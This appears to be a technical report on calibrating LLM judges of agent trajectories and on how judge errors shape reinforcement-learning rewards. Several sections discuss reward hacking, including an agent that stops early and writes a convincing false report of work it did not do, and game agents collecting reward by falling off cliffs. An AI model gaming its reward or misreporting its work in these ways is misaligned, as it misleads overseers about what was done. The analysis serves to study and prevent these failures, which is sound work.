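Developers can get a confidence from a language model in at least three ways. They can prompt it for a number. They can have it answer yes or no and read off the probabilities that it assigns to the two words before it picks one:

confidence = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

They can also run the judge several times and use the share of runs that end in a pass. That share measures how consistent the judge is, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time appears certain. It is also coarse, since five runs allow only six values.

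The methods can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had models write their confidence as a decimal, then averaged the ten possible first digits, weighted by their probabilities. It used questions rather than trajectories. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so evaluators should state which one they tested.

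Kaddour and colleagues collected stated confidences on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. One agent wrote each fix, and a separate agent running the same model reviewed it. The reviewer could read the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Fixes that were correct | Average confidence | Ordering accuracy | Ordering accuracy when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
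| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The reviewers were overconfident and ranked barely better than chance. Models that estimated whether the task was doable without seeing the fix ranked slightly better (53% to 64%), though the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. The models were also overconfident about fixes by other models, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

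Training may be part of the reason judges are overconfident. Leng and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that the reward models used to train chatbots gave higher rewards to answers that expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality. A chatbot trained on such rewards learns to sound sure. They reduced the problem in two ways, by including confidence statements in the reward model's training and by adjusting each reward according to how it compared with a running average of past rewards. Their evidence comes from chat, so it doesn't establish why judges of trajectories are overconfident.

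Stated numbers can work well on other material. In Chen's tests of the robot judge RoboJev, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol saw four frames of a video and stated a probability of success. Their ordering accuracy was about 99% on the SO-101 arm and 86% to 87% on unfamiliar labs and robots. RoboJev's base model also saw four frames, but its scores came from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". Its accuracy was 98% and 88%. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how confidence was obtained, but it gives no sign that stated numbers are much worse for ranking robot videos.

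**Token probabilities.** Where the score comes from seems to matter more with weaker models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOPReward* that small open models understand a video better than they can express in numbers. Their method shows the model the video with a statement that the robot completes the task, and uses the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward. Repeating this for longer and longer portions of the video gives a progress curve.

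The success detection test used 279 attempts, 129 of which had failed. With Qwen3-VL 8B, TOPReward had an ordering accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 72.8% for GVL, which has the same model state a number for each frame. The comparison isn't quite even, because GVL scored each attempt by how well its numbers followed the order of the frames, while TOPReward combined results from two different prompts. One result was the rise in the odds of "True" from the start of the video to the end, and the other was the odds of "Yes" for the whole video. TOPReward put both on a common scale and added them.

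That combined score is not a probability, and Chen, Harrison and colleagues don't report ECE or a Brier score. Their other figures suggest that the raw probabilities would be poorly calibrated. On 150 successful attempts, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68, or a probability of about 19%. When they paired the same videos with the wrong instruction, the average fell to −5.04, or about 0.6%. The gap shows that the model uses the instruction, but anyone who took 19% as the chance of success would reject most of these successes. Some of the remaining probability may have gone to other ways of agreeing, such as "Yes".

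The rescaled progress curves can't be used to compare attempts, because the method sets each attempt's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. A failed attempt therefore also reaches 1 at some point.

Token probabilities are also sensitive to formatting. Wrapping the same prompt in the markers that separate turns in a chat lowered the average value-order correlation from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2 8B.

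A probability is useful as a score only if it refers to the outcome being judged. Many robot policies choose their movements as tokens, and each token's probability reflects confidence in that movement rather than in the whole task. A policy can assign a high probability to its next movement while heading for the wrong object. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) found that token probabilities ranked successes above failures only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. After training on successful and failed attempts, the figure rose to 73%, while the policy's success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

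**Agreement between samples.** Huang and colleagues compared action probabilities with a method from *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that averages those probabilities over several rewordings of the instruction. Of the methods they tested, this is the closest to repeated sampling, although it samples actions instead of verdicts.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Time per estimate |
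|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 0.092 | 0.176 | 65 ms |
| Average over reworded instructions | 0.028 | 0.165 | 713 ms |
| VLAConf | 0.119 | 0.107 | 65 ms |

This policy succeeded about 78% of the time, so always predicting 78% would give a Brier score of about 0.17. The action probabilities did no better, and rewording did only slightly better while using eleven times as much computation. Rewording had a low ECE largely because its scores were all close to the average success rate.

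VLAConf had the worst ECE but by far the best Brier score. It trains a small network on the policy's internal features, rather than its outputs, to predict random labels of +1 and −1 for states from successful demonstrations. Where many demonstrations passed through similar states, the random labels average out and the network's output shrinks towards zero. An output far from zero therefore means that few successful demonstrations were in a similar state at the same stage of the task. VLAConf then converts the output into a probability, using attempts with known results.

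### Confidence during an attempt

A score given before the attempt ends needs a clear definition of what it predicts. Suppose a robot is halfway through a task it nearly always completes. The probability that it has already finished is 0, and the probability that it will finish is perhaps 0.95. RoboJev estimates whether the task was complete at the end of the video, while VLAConf estimates whether it will eventually be completed. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* extends the Brier score to predictions made throughout an attempt and shows that the best possible predictions equal the policy's value function, which is its expected reward from that point on. Those predictions depend on the policy as well as the scene, so they go out of date when training changes the policy.

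A judge can be calibrated on each step and still be miscalibrated on the whole attempt. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 35% when errors are independent and 90% when they always occur together. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors on real agent traces were related from step to step, so multiplying the steps' confidences would give the wrong probability for the whole attempt. They also found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and that averaging over all stages hid overconfidence late in the attempt. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that most methods use only the final action, and collects token probabilities from every step instead.

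### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Developers can correct a judge's confidences after the fact, using trajectories whose outcomes they know. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which changes all scores with a single number T:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Chen set T to 0.9 for RoboJev because that value made the outcomes of separate validation videos most probable. With this T, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.82, because its odds rise from 4 to 4.67.

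A T of 0.9 is a small correction that never moves a score by more than about 2.4 points. RoboJev's ECE on the SO-101 arm was 0.032, compared with 0.114 for its base model, so most of the difference must come from its training on robot videos. On unfamiliar labs and robots, its ECE was 0.148 and its Brier score rose from 0.033 to 0.162. Its scores there were often too low, and Chen advises against taking them at face value.

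Temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct the judge in the five-bin example, whose 0.5 should be 0.30. Platt scaling can, because it also shifts the scores:

log of the new odds = a × old score + b

The developer fits a and b to the known outcomes. Huang and colleagues used this for VLAConf's final step.

Isotonic regression replaces scores with observed success rates, adjusted so that a higher score never gets a lower rate. In the five-bin example, the rates already rise from 0.05 to 0.65, so they become the new scores. If the middle bin had contained only 2 successes, its rate of 0.10 would have been below the previous bin's 0.15. The method would then have merged the two bins and given both a rate of (3 + 2) ÷ 40 = 0.125. Because isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve, it needs more labelled trajectories. With few of them, the fitted curve follows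 chance variation.

### What recalibration can change

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are increasing transformations, so they don't change how trajectories rank. A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of eight attempts will get the same attempt before and after calibration. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two trajectories either, but it can merge bins and so give the same score to trajectories that originally scored differently.

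Recalibration changes verdicts that use a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, the judge in the five-bin example originally passes 40 trajectories, of which 22 succeeded (55%). After recalibration, it passes only the 20 in the top bin, of which 13 succeeded (65%). The developer could have got the same result by raising the cut-off on the original scores to 0.8, but recalibration also lets them read each score as the chance of success.

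Calibration can also change comparisons across tasks if each task has its own curve. Suppose an attempt at an easy task scores 0.7 and an attempt at a hard one scores 0.8. If 0.7 means a 90% chance of success on the easy task and 0.8 means 40% on the hard one, calibration reverses their order. With a single curve for all tasks, the attempt at the hard task would still rank higher. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that selecting an attempt requires only the order of the candidates, so this matters mainly when scores from different tasks go into the same decision.

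No increasing transformation can separate successes from failures that the judge scored alike. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's confidences and reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the ordering accuracy was still 58%. Because the confidences barely distinguished successes from failures, the rescaled scores must all have been fairly close to the average success rate.

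Changing the prompt can add information, but doesn't always. When Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs, its confidence fell by about the same amount on correct fixes (11 points) as on incorrect ones (12 points). Its ECE improved to 0.30, which is worse than Platt scaling achieved without a new prompt. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 8 points on correct fixes and 16 on incorrect ones. The prompt may have helped it detect real faults, but with 100 tasks, the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

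### Correcting a success rate

If a developer only wants to know how often an agent succeeds, there is no need to correct individual scores. The judge passes some successes and some failures, so:

observed pass rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true success rate gives the correction applied earlier to the judge at three success rates. That judge has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so an observed pass rate of 24% corresponds to a true success rate of (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges. The formula corrects only the overall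 rate, so a third of this judge's passes are still wrong and the formula doesn't identify which ones.

The two error rates come from a labelled sample, so they are uncertain too. With 100 labelled failures, a false positive rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, which adds about 3.4 points to the standard error of the corrected rate. The formula can also give a negative success rate. If this judge passed 8% of an agent's attempts, the corrected rate would be −3%.

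Mistakes in the error rates matter more when the judge is weak. If the true false positive rate is higher than the measured one by some amount, then:

error in the corrected rate = that amount × (1 − true rate) ÷ (true positive rate − measured false positive rate)

On the Browserbase trajectories, where people passed about 17% of attempts, the denominator was 0.61 for the Universal Verifier and 0.28 for WebVoyager's judge running on GPT-4o. Underestimating the false positive rate by 5 points would raise the corrected success rate by about 7 points with the Universal Verifier and 15 points with WebVoyager's judge.

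*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates to compare different models. Suppose two agents each succeed 20% of the time, and the judge passes 80% of either agent's successes. It also wrongly passes 10% of the first agent's failures and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second agent describes its failures more persuasively. The judge therefore passes 24% of the first agent's attempts and 32% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first agent's error rates gives estimated success rates of 20% and 31%, an 11-point gap between agents that succeed equally often.

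### When the success rate changes

A confidence that is right for one agent can be badly wrong for a weaker one, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a developer calibrates the judge on the batch in which 20% of attempts succeed, and the judge passes 80% of the successful attempts and 10% of the failed ones. A pass gets a confidence of 0.67, the judge's precision on that batch, and a fail gets 0.05, because 40 of the 760 attempts it fails are successes.

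If the developer then uses the judge on the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, a pass still comes with a confidence of 0.67, but the judge's precision is only 0.30.

If the error rates really are the same, no new labels are needed to repair this. The success-rate correction turns the observed 13.5% of passes into a true rate of 5%, and the developer can then adjust the odds:

new odds = old odds × (new success odds ÷ old success odds)

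The odds of success given a pass were originally 2. The overall odds of success fell from 0.25 to 0.053, so the odds given a pass fall in proportion to 0.42, which is a probability of 30%.

In practice, a new agent or setting usually changes the error rates too, so the developer needs new labels. Huang and colleagues refitted Platt scaling for each altered version of their benchmark, including one where the policy's success rate fell from 78% to 34%. VLAConf's ECE of 0.03 on that version was achieved with new labels, so it doesn't show whether the old curve would have worked.

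The same problem can go unnoticed within a single benchmark. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 35% success rate, and half are hard, with a 5% success rate, so the overall rate is 20%. A confidence of 0.67 for a pass is correct on average, but passes are right 81% of the time on easy tasks and only 30% of the time on hard ones. The judge is too cautious about the easy tasks and far too confident about the hard ones, yet the ECE over all the tasks would be zero.

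## How a judge's errors act once its score is the reward

When a judge's verdict is used as the reward, training reinforces whatever behaviour the judge passes, including behaviour it passes by mistake. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but if a mistake is tied to something the agent can learn to do, that behaviour may become the agent's main way of earning reward.

### When errors depend only on success

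Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Every successful attempt has the same chance of passing, and so does every failed one. The expected reward is then the judge's pass rate, and rearranging the formula behind the success-rate correction gives:

expected reward = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × success rate

Training depends mainly on the slope, which is the difference between the rate at which the judge passes successful attempts and the rate at which it passes failed ones. A judge with rates of 0.80 and 0.10 gives an average reward of 0.135 to a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, 0.31 to one that succeeds 30% of the time, and 0.80 to one that always succeeds. Every policy's average includes the same 0.10, so it doesn't affect which policy earns more. As long as the slope is positive, a policy that succeeds more often earns a higher average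 reward.

That is a low bar. Even WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o, which passed 60% of the failures in the Browserbase set, clears it.

### The analysis in *Rate or Fate?*

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what such errors do to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common way to train language models. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

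advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Write J for the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and q for the share of attempts that the judge passes. On average, the advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J ÷ σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)). If f is the policy's failure rate on a task, then:

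rate of change of f = −learning rate × (J ÷ σ) × f² × (1 − f)²

If J is positive, the failure rate falls towards zero. If J is zero, training doesn't systematically raise or lower it, and if J is negative, it rises towards one. The last two factors also imply that a policy that never succeeds at a task can't learn it this way, because it has no successes to reinforce.

The title refers to the claim that, when J is positive, errors change the rate of learning but not its final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a judge with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one, but by their equation this holds only when the policy succeeds about half the time. For a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, a judge with false-positive and false-negative rates of 25% slows learning by a factor of about four, because false positives among the many failures increase σ.

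They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and they then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first try.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
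|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at zero, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment doesn't show that noisy and clean rewards lead to the same final result, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have ended.

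The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ by only about eight problems, but the gap fits the equation. At a success rate of 12.8%, σ is 0.44 for the judge that makes only false positives and 0.19 for the one that makes only false negatives, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with the second judge. Above a success rate of 50%, the advantage would reverse. Rad and colleagues instead explain the gap by saying that errors shrink faster in the long run if there are no false negatives, but that would favour the judge that makes only false positives, which did worse.

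The claim about the final result also fails when training includes a KL penalty, which many developers use to limit how far the trained policy's choices move from the original policy's. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the policy stops changing when the effect of the reward balances that of the penalty. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy stays closer to the original. Their experiments set the penalty to zero, so they did not test this.

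More importantly, the chance that they flipped a verdict depended only on whether the program was correct. Their tasks were single programs, with no robot, web page or game for the agent to act in. A judge of trajectories can be misled by specific features, such as a confident false claim or a misleading last screenshot, and an agent can learn to produce those.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

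If a developer knows both error rates, they can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first, which they call backward correction, reverses the formula for each attempt:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

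If the judge passes 0.80 of successes and 0.10 of failures, the corrected reward is 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or 1.29, for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. The average reward is then 0.80 × 1.29 − 0.20 × 0.14 = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors cancel out over many attempts.

The forward correction needs only the judge's false negative rate. An attempt the judge passes gets a weight equal to that rate (0.20 here), and one it fails gets the rate minus 1 (−0.80). Successes then have an average weight of 0 and failures −0.70, so training only pushes the policy away from failures.

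Neither correction would have an effect in ordinary GRPO, because both only rescale or shift the rewards, and GRPO removes such changes when it subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skipped this standardisation for the corrected rewards. Their theory also implies that uncorrected rewards already move the model in the right direction on average, so a correction can mainly change the size of the updates, their variability and their balance with the KL penalty.

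The measured gains were larger than this suggests. In one test on maths problems, the false positive rate was 20% and the false negative rate was 5% or 45%, depending on how the answer was formatted. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 20.3% of the problems before training, 17.6% after training on uncorrected rewards, and 31.2% and 31.9% with the two corrections. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so under the fixed-rate theory accuracy should have improved slowly without a correction, but it fell. Dropping the standardisation may also have contributed to the gain, but no run tested this without also correcting the rewards.

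A second test used real errors. A program checked each answer against the solution, and a small language model rechecked some of the answers the program had rejected, which gave a running estimate of the program's false negative rate. The forward correction raised the accuracy of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points compared with training on the program's verdicts alone. All four models did worse when the rewards came directly from an LLM judge than when they came from the program. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after training on the judge's rewards.

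The corrections also depend on the estimated error rates. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong estimates, backward correction performed worst if the estimates were too high. For example, estimating 20% false positives and 30% false negatives shrinks the divisor from 0.70 to 0.50, which exaggerates every reward. Forward correction was less sensitive to wrong estimates.

If a judge's errors depend on what an attempt contains, both corrections leave a bias that the two overall rates can't remove. Cai and colleagues cite findings that LLM judges passed between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. Learning to write that phrase is much easier for a policy than learning mathematics.

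### A failure that pays better than trying

Suppose the earlier judge, which passes 80% of successes and 10% of ordinary failures, also passes 60% of one particular kind of failure, such as when the agent stops early and writes a convincing report of work it didn't do. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise fails in ordinary ways gets an average reward of 0.31. A policy that never succeeds but always fails in this particular way gets 0.60. To match that, a policy with only ordinary failures would have to succeed (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 71% of the time.

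Testing the judge before training is unlikely to reveal the problem. If 1 in 100 of the failures in the validation set is of this kind, the measured false positive rate is:

0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.105

Without these failures, the rate would have been 0.100. Even with 1,000 labelled failures, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1 percentage point, twice the difference these failures make. With 100 labelled failures, there is a 37% chance that the set contains none of this kind.

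Training changes how common it is. Suppose the policy can't do a certain task, and a developer repeatedly trains it to imitate the attempts that pass. If the policy copies them perfectly, the mix of attempts after each round matches the mix of those that passed in the round before:

| Rounds of training | Failures of the special kind | Share that the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
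| 1 | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 44.3% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 56.5% |

The average reward rises more than fivefold, although the policy never completes the task. The judge's false positive rate is an average over the failures the policy produces, and it rises because training replaces failures that the judge catches with ones it misses. The judge is no less accurate than before on any particular kind of attempt. A rate measured on the old policy's attempts gives almost no weight to the failures that the judge misses.

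The outcome is different if the policy can sometimes do the task. Suppose 5% of its first attempts succeed, 1% fail in the special way and the rest fail in ordinary ways. After three rounds of the same training, 89% succeed and only about 7% fail in the special way, because the judge passes successes more often. Such failures are therefore most dangerous when the policy rarely completes the task or when success is much harder to learn. They are also dangerous if the judge passes them more often than successes. For example, if the judge passed 90% of these failures, a policy that always failed this way would earn more reward than one that always succeeded, and unlimited training would favour the failure.

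A developer can catch this by labelling new attempts during training. In the example, people would find after two rounds that the judge passes 23% of failures instead of 10%. Recalibrating with the original validation set wouldn't help, since the problem barely appears there.

### What happened with earlier reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before LLM judges became common. They studied reward models, which are language models trained on people's preferences to give a response a single score. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised a policy against them.

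At first, both scores rose. With further optimisation, the smaller model's score continued to rise while the larger model's score fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original, these formulas fit the larger model's score:

best of n samples: score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: score = d × (α − β × log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A developer who watches only the reward cannot tell when the score has passed its peak.

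Gao and colleagues also explain why random error isn't enough to cause the fall. Suppose the smaller model's score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then the share of any gain that is real is, on average:

variance of true score ÷ (variance of true score + variance of noise)

When the true score and the error have equal variances, half of every gain in the measured score is a gain in the true score. The true score rises more slowly than the measured one but never falls, just as random errors in a pass-or-fail judge reduce the slope of the reward without reversing it. Since the true score did fall, the reward models' errors must have had some other structure.

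Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of more preference data, so a developer can't use their formulas to work out how many labels would prevent the fall. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty didn't help and acted like stopping training early, although they warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

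*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of human ones. This evidence all comes from text responses and older models, so the numbers don't apply to a 2026 judge of trajectories. The rise and fall is still a reason to keep checking the reward against an independent measure.

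### False positives in three games

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents in three multi-step games where an agent rarely earns a reward by chance: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game; and a Minigrid task in which the agent must visit objects in a given order. Each agent received the game's own reward plus a reward for following a written walkthrough.

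These extra rewards came from a model called CLIP, not a prompted judge. CLIP turned the instruction and the agent's recent behaviour into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the reward measured how closely the two embeddings pointed in the same direction. One version, Pixl2R, used only the latest frame, while another, ELLM-, used several. This measure can give a high score to an attempt that shares most of its content with the instruction but gets the decisive part wrong. The researchers found that scores stayed high when they added "do not" to an instruction, played the agent's behaviour backwards or swapped the order of two steps.

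The most important comparison is with an agent that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of a walkthrough reward. The score in the table combines the success rates on the different parts of each game, so higher is better. BiMI is the reward that Huang, Liu and colleagues designed to reduce false positives.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
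|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without BiMI, agents trained with the walkthrough rewards did worse than agents given no extra reward in all three games, though the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were small. Agents in that game collected rewards for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, part of the harm came from the walkthrough itself, a fixed list of steps that didn't cover events such as a zombie attack.

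Huang, Liu and colleagues report that, before training, both reward models had a precision of about 98% on validation data from Crafter, and conclude that the agents' behaviour differed too much from that data. The 98% figure is doubtful, because the recall and F1 scores they report for the same models, if calculated in the standard way, imply a precision of only 62% to 76%. The mismatch is still plausible, because the models had learned from expert play and then had to score beginners.

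### Simulated errors in Montezuma's Revenge

To separate false positives from other problems, Huang, Liu and colleagues replaced the embedding model with rewards calculated from the agent's true position in the game. In one test, adding a small one-off reward of 0.1 in some wrong places did more harm than removing the reward from some of the correct ones.

A more detailed test required the agent to get through three rooms. The learning score in the table is higher if the agent collects reward sooner.

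| Reward added to the game's own | Learning score | Attempts that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Correct walkthrough rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and correct walkthrough rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and rewards for steps in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

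When rewards were given near each target, an agent could earn some reward by falling off a cliff close to the right place. When instructions could be rewarded in any order, the agent kept trying to follow the last one, to walk to the door, without first fetching the key that opens it. The novelty bonus wasn't enough to stop this.

Huang, Liu and colleagues treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as one whose walkthrough rewards are all false negatives. On that basis, losing every correct reward lowers the learning score by 0.058, which is within the margin of error, while false positives lower it by more than 0.4. The first loss is small only because the novelty bonus could solve the task alone. Without the bonus, the agent with no walkthrough rewards never reached the exit, while the one with correct rewards always did.

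### The theoretical argument

Huang, Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that false positives are worse. They treat the extra reward as an estimate h(s) of how much the agent can still earn from state s, and compare it with V*(s), the most that the best policy could earn from there. Their bound on the harm done by a bad estimate has two parts:

1. the sum of V* − h along the path that the best policy would take
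2. the sum of h − Ṽ* along the agent's own path, where Ṽ* is the best achievable value once the extra reward is included

An estimate that is too low increases the first sum, which can't exceed what the best policy would earn. An estimate that is too high can increase the second, which depends on which states the agent visits, so an agent that seeks out overrated states keeps collecting overestimates.

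The argument assumes that the agent's state reveals whether it has followed an instruction, and that the walkthrough leads towards the goal. It also compares upper bounds on the harm, and a higher upper bound doesn't prove that the actual harm is greater.

There is a further gap. The second sum is guaranteed not to be positive only if the estimate is "pessimistic", meaning that for every state:

h(s) ≤ the best available value of (immediate reward + discount × expected h of the next state)

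This condition is stricter than never overestimating a state, though Huang, Liu and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Suppose h(s) is 0.5, the true value is 0.6, and the reward model misses the agent's progress in every possible next state, so that h is 0 there. With no immediate reward, the right-hand side is 0 and the condition fails, even though h doesn't overestimate any state. False negatives can therefore break the guarantee too. The simulations support the idea that agents seek out overrated states, and that idea doesn't depend on this proof.

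### Why the formula is symmetric and the games are not

In the formula for expected reward, one extra percentage point of false positives reduces the slope by exactly as much as one extra point of false negatives. The formula assumes that errors occur at fixed rates, so the results from the games don't contradict it. In the games, false positives occurred in particular places that the agent could go to deliberately, and it collected more false rewards as it learned.

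The false negatives in the simulation were also tied to particular places, but an agent gains nothing by seeking out a place where it gets no reward. If a judge rejects one way of doing a task and accepts another, the policy can learn the accepted way, and little may be lost. The harm is serious if the judge rejects the only way the policy can do the task, because the policy then gets no reward for success and has nothing to learn from.

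Rare success also makes false positives more harmful, even if they are random. For a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 9.5 wrong passes per 1,000 attempts, while raising the false negative rate by one point removes 0.5 correct passes. Both changes affect the slope equally, but the wrong passes add more noise, as in the Python experiment. A developer setting the cut-off for a weak agent therefore has good reason to make it strict, provided some successes still pass.

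### What BiMI changes

BiMI (binary mutual information) replaces the continuous similarity score with a single reward for each instruction:

reward = max(pass − frequency, 0)

Here "pass" is 1 if the similarity exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The frequency is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the same instruction passed. If "climb the ladder" passed on 60% of time steps, which suggests that the model detects it whatever the agent does, a pass is worth only 0.40. For an instruction that passed on 5% of time steps, a pass is worth 0.95.

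The cut-off is set so that 90% of correct examples pass. This fixes the true positive rate on those examples but not the false positive rate, which depends on how the model scores failures. If it scores most failures about as high as successes, most of them will pass too.

BiMI, which filters out false positives, improved both reward models in Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. It made both worse in Crafter, where an agent must keep drinking water to survive and BiMI reduced the reward for drinking. Combining BiMI with a novelty bonus worked much better than the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about as well in Minigrid and clearly worse in Crafter. There was therefore a strong reason to use the walkthrough rewards only in Montezuma's Revenge.

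### Small errors that add up over steps

BiMI pays only once per instruction, which also avoids a problem with judges that score every step. Suppose a judge overrates each step by 0.1 and the reward is the sum of the step scores:

total reward = correct total + 0.1 × number of steps

A judge that scores every step 0.1 too high adds 2 to the total reward of a 20-step trajectory and 5 to that of a 50-step one. If finishing the task is worth 1, an agent gains three times as much by taking 30 extra steps as by finishing it. The same error in a single score for the whole attempt would be harmless, because every attempt would get the same extra 0.1 and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group's average reward.

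In the original version of the walkthrough rewards, the system moved on to the next instruction once the agent had collected a total reward of 2.0 for the current one. A constant excess of 0.1 per step would reach that total after 20 steps, so the system would treat the instruction as completed even if the agent had stood still.

An error in the other direction favours shorter trajectories. If a judge underrates each step by 0.1, the 20-step trajectory loses 2 points and the 50-step one loses 5, so an agent may earn more reward by giving up early than by finishing a long task.

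Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each step counts for 95% as much as the one before, the excess is about 1.3 after 20 steps and 1.8 after 50. If the judge estimates progress, a better solution is to reward the change in its estimate from one step to the next. Without discounting, those changes add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so a constant excess cancels out however long the agent takes. Errors that grow during the attempt don't cancel, and an agent can still earn reward by making the task look more complete in the last frame than it is.

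## What happened when agents were trained on judges' scores

If agreement with people is a good test of a reward, judges that agree more with people should train better agents. Lee and colleagues tested this in Robomimic, a simulator for robot arms, before using their RoboReward judge on a real robot. They started with policies pretrained on demonstrations of three tasks and fine-tuned them with DSRL, a reinforcement-learning method. The judge gave each attempt a single score at the end, based on a video.

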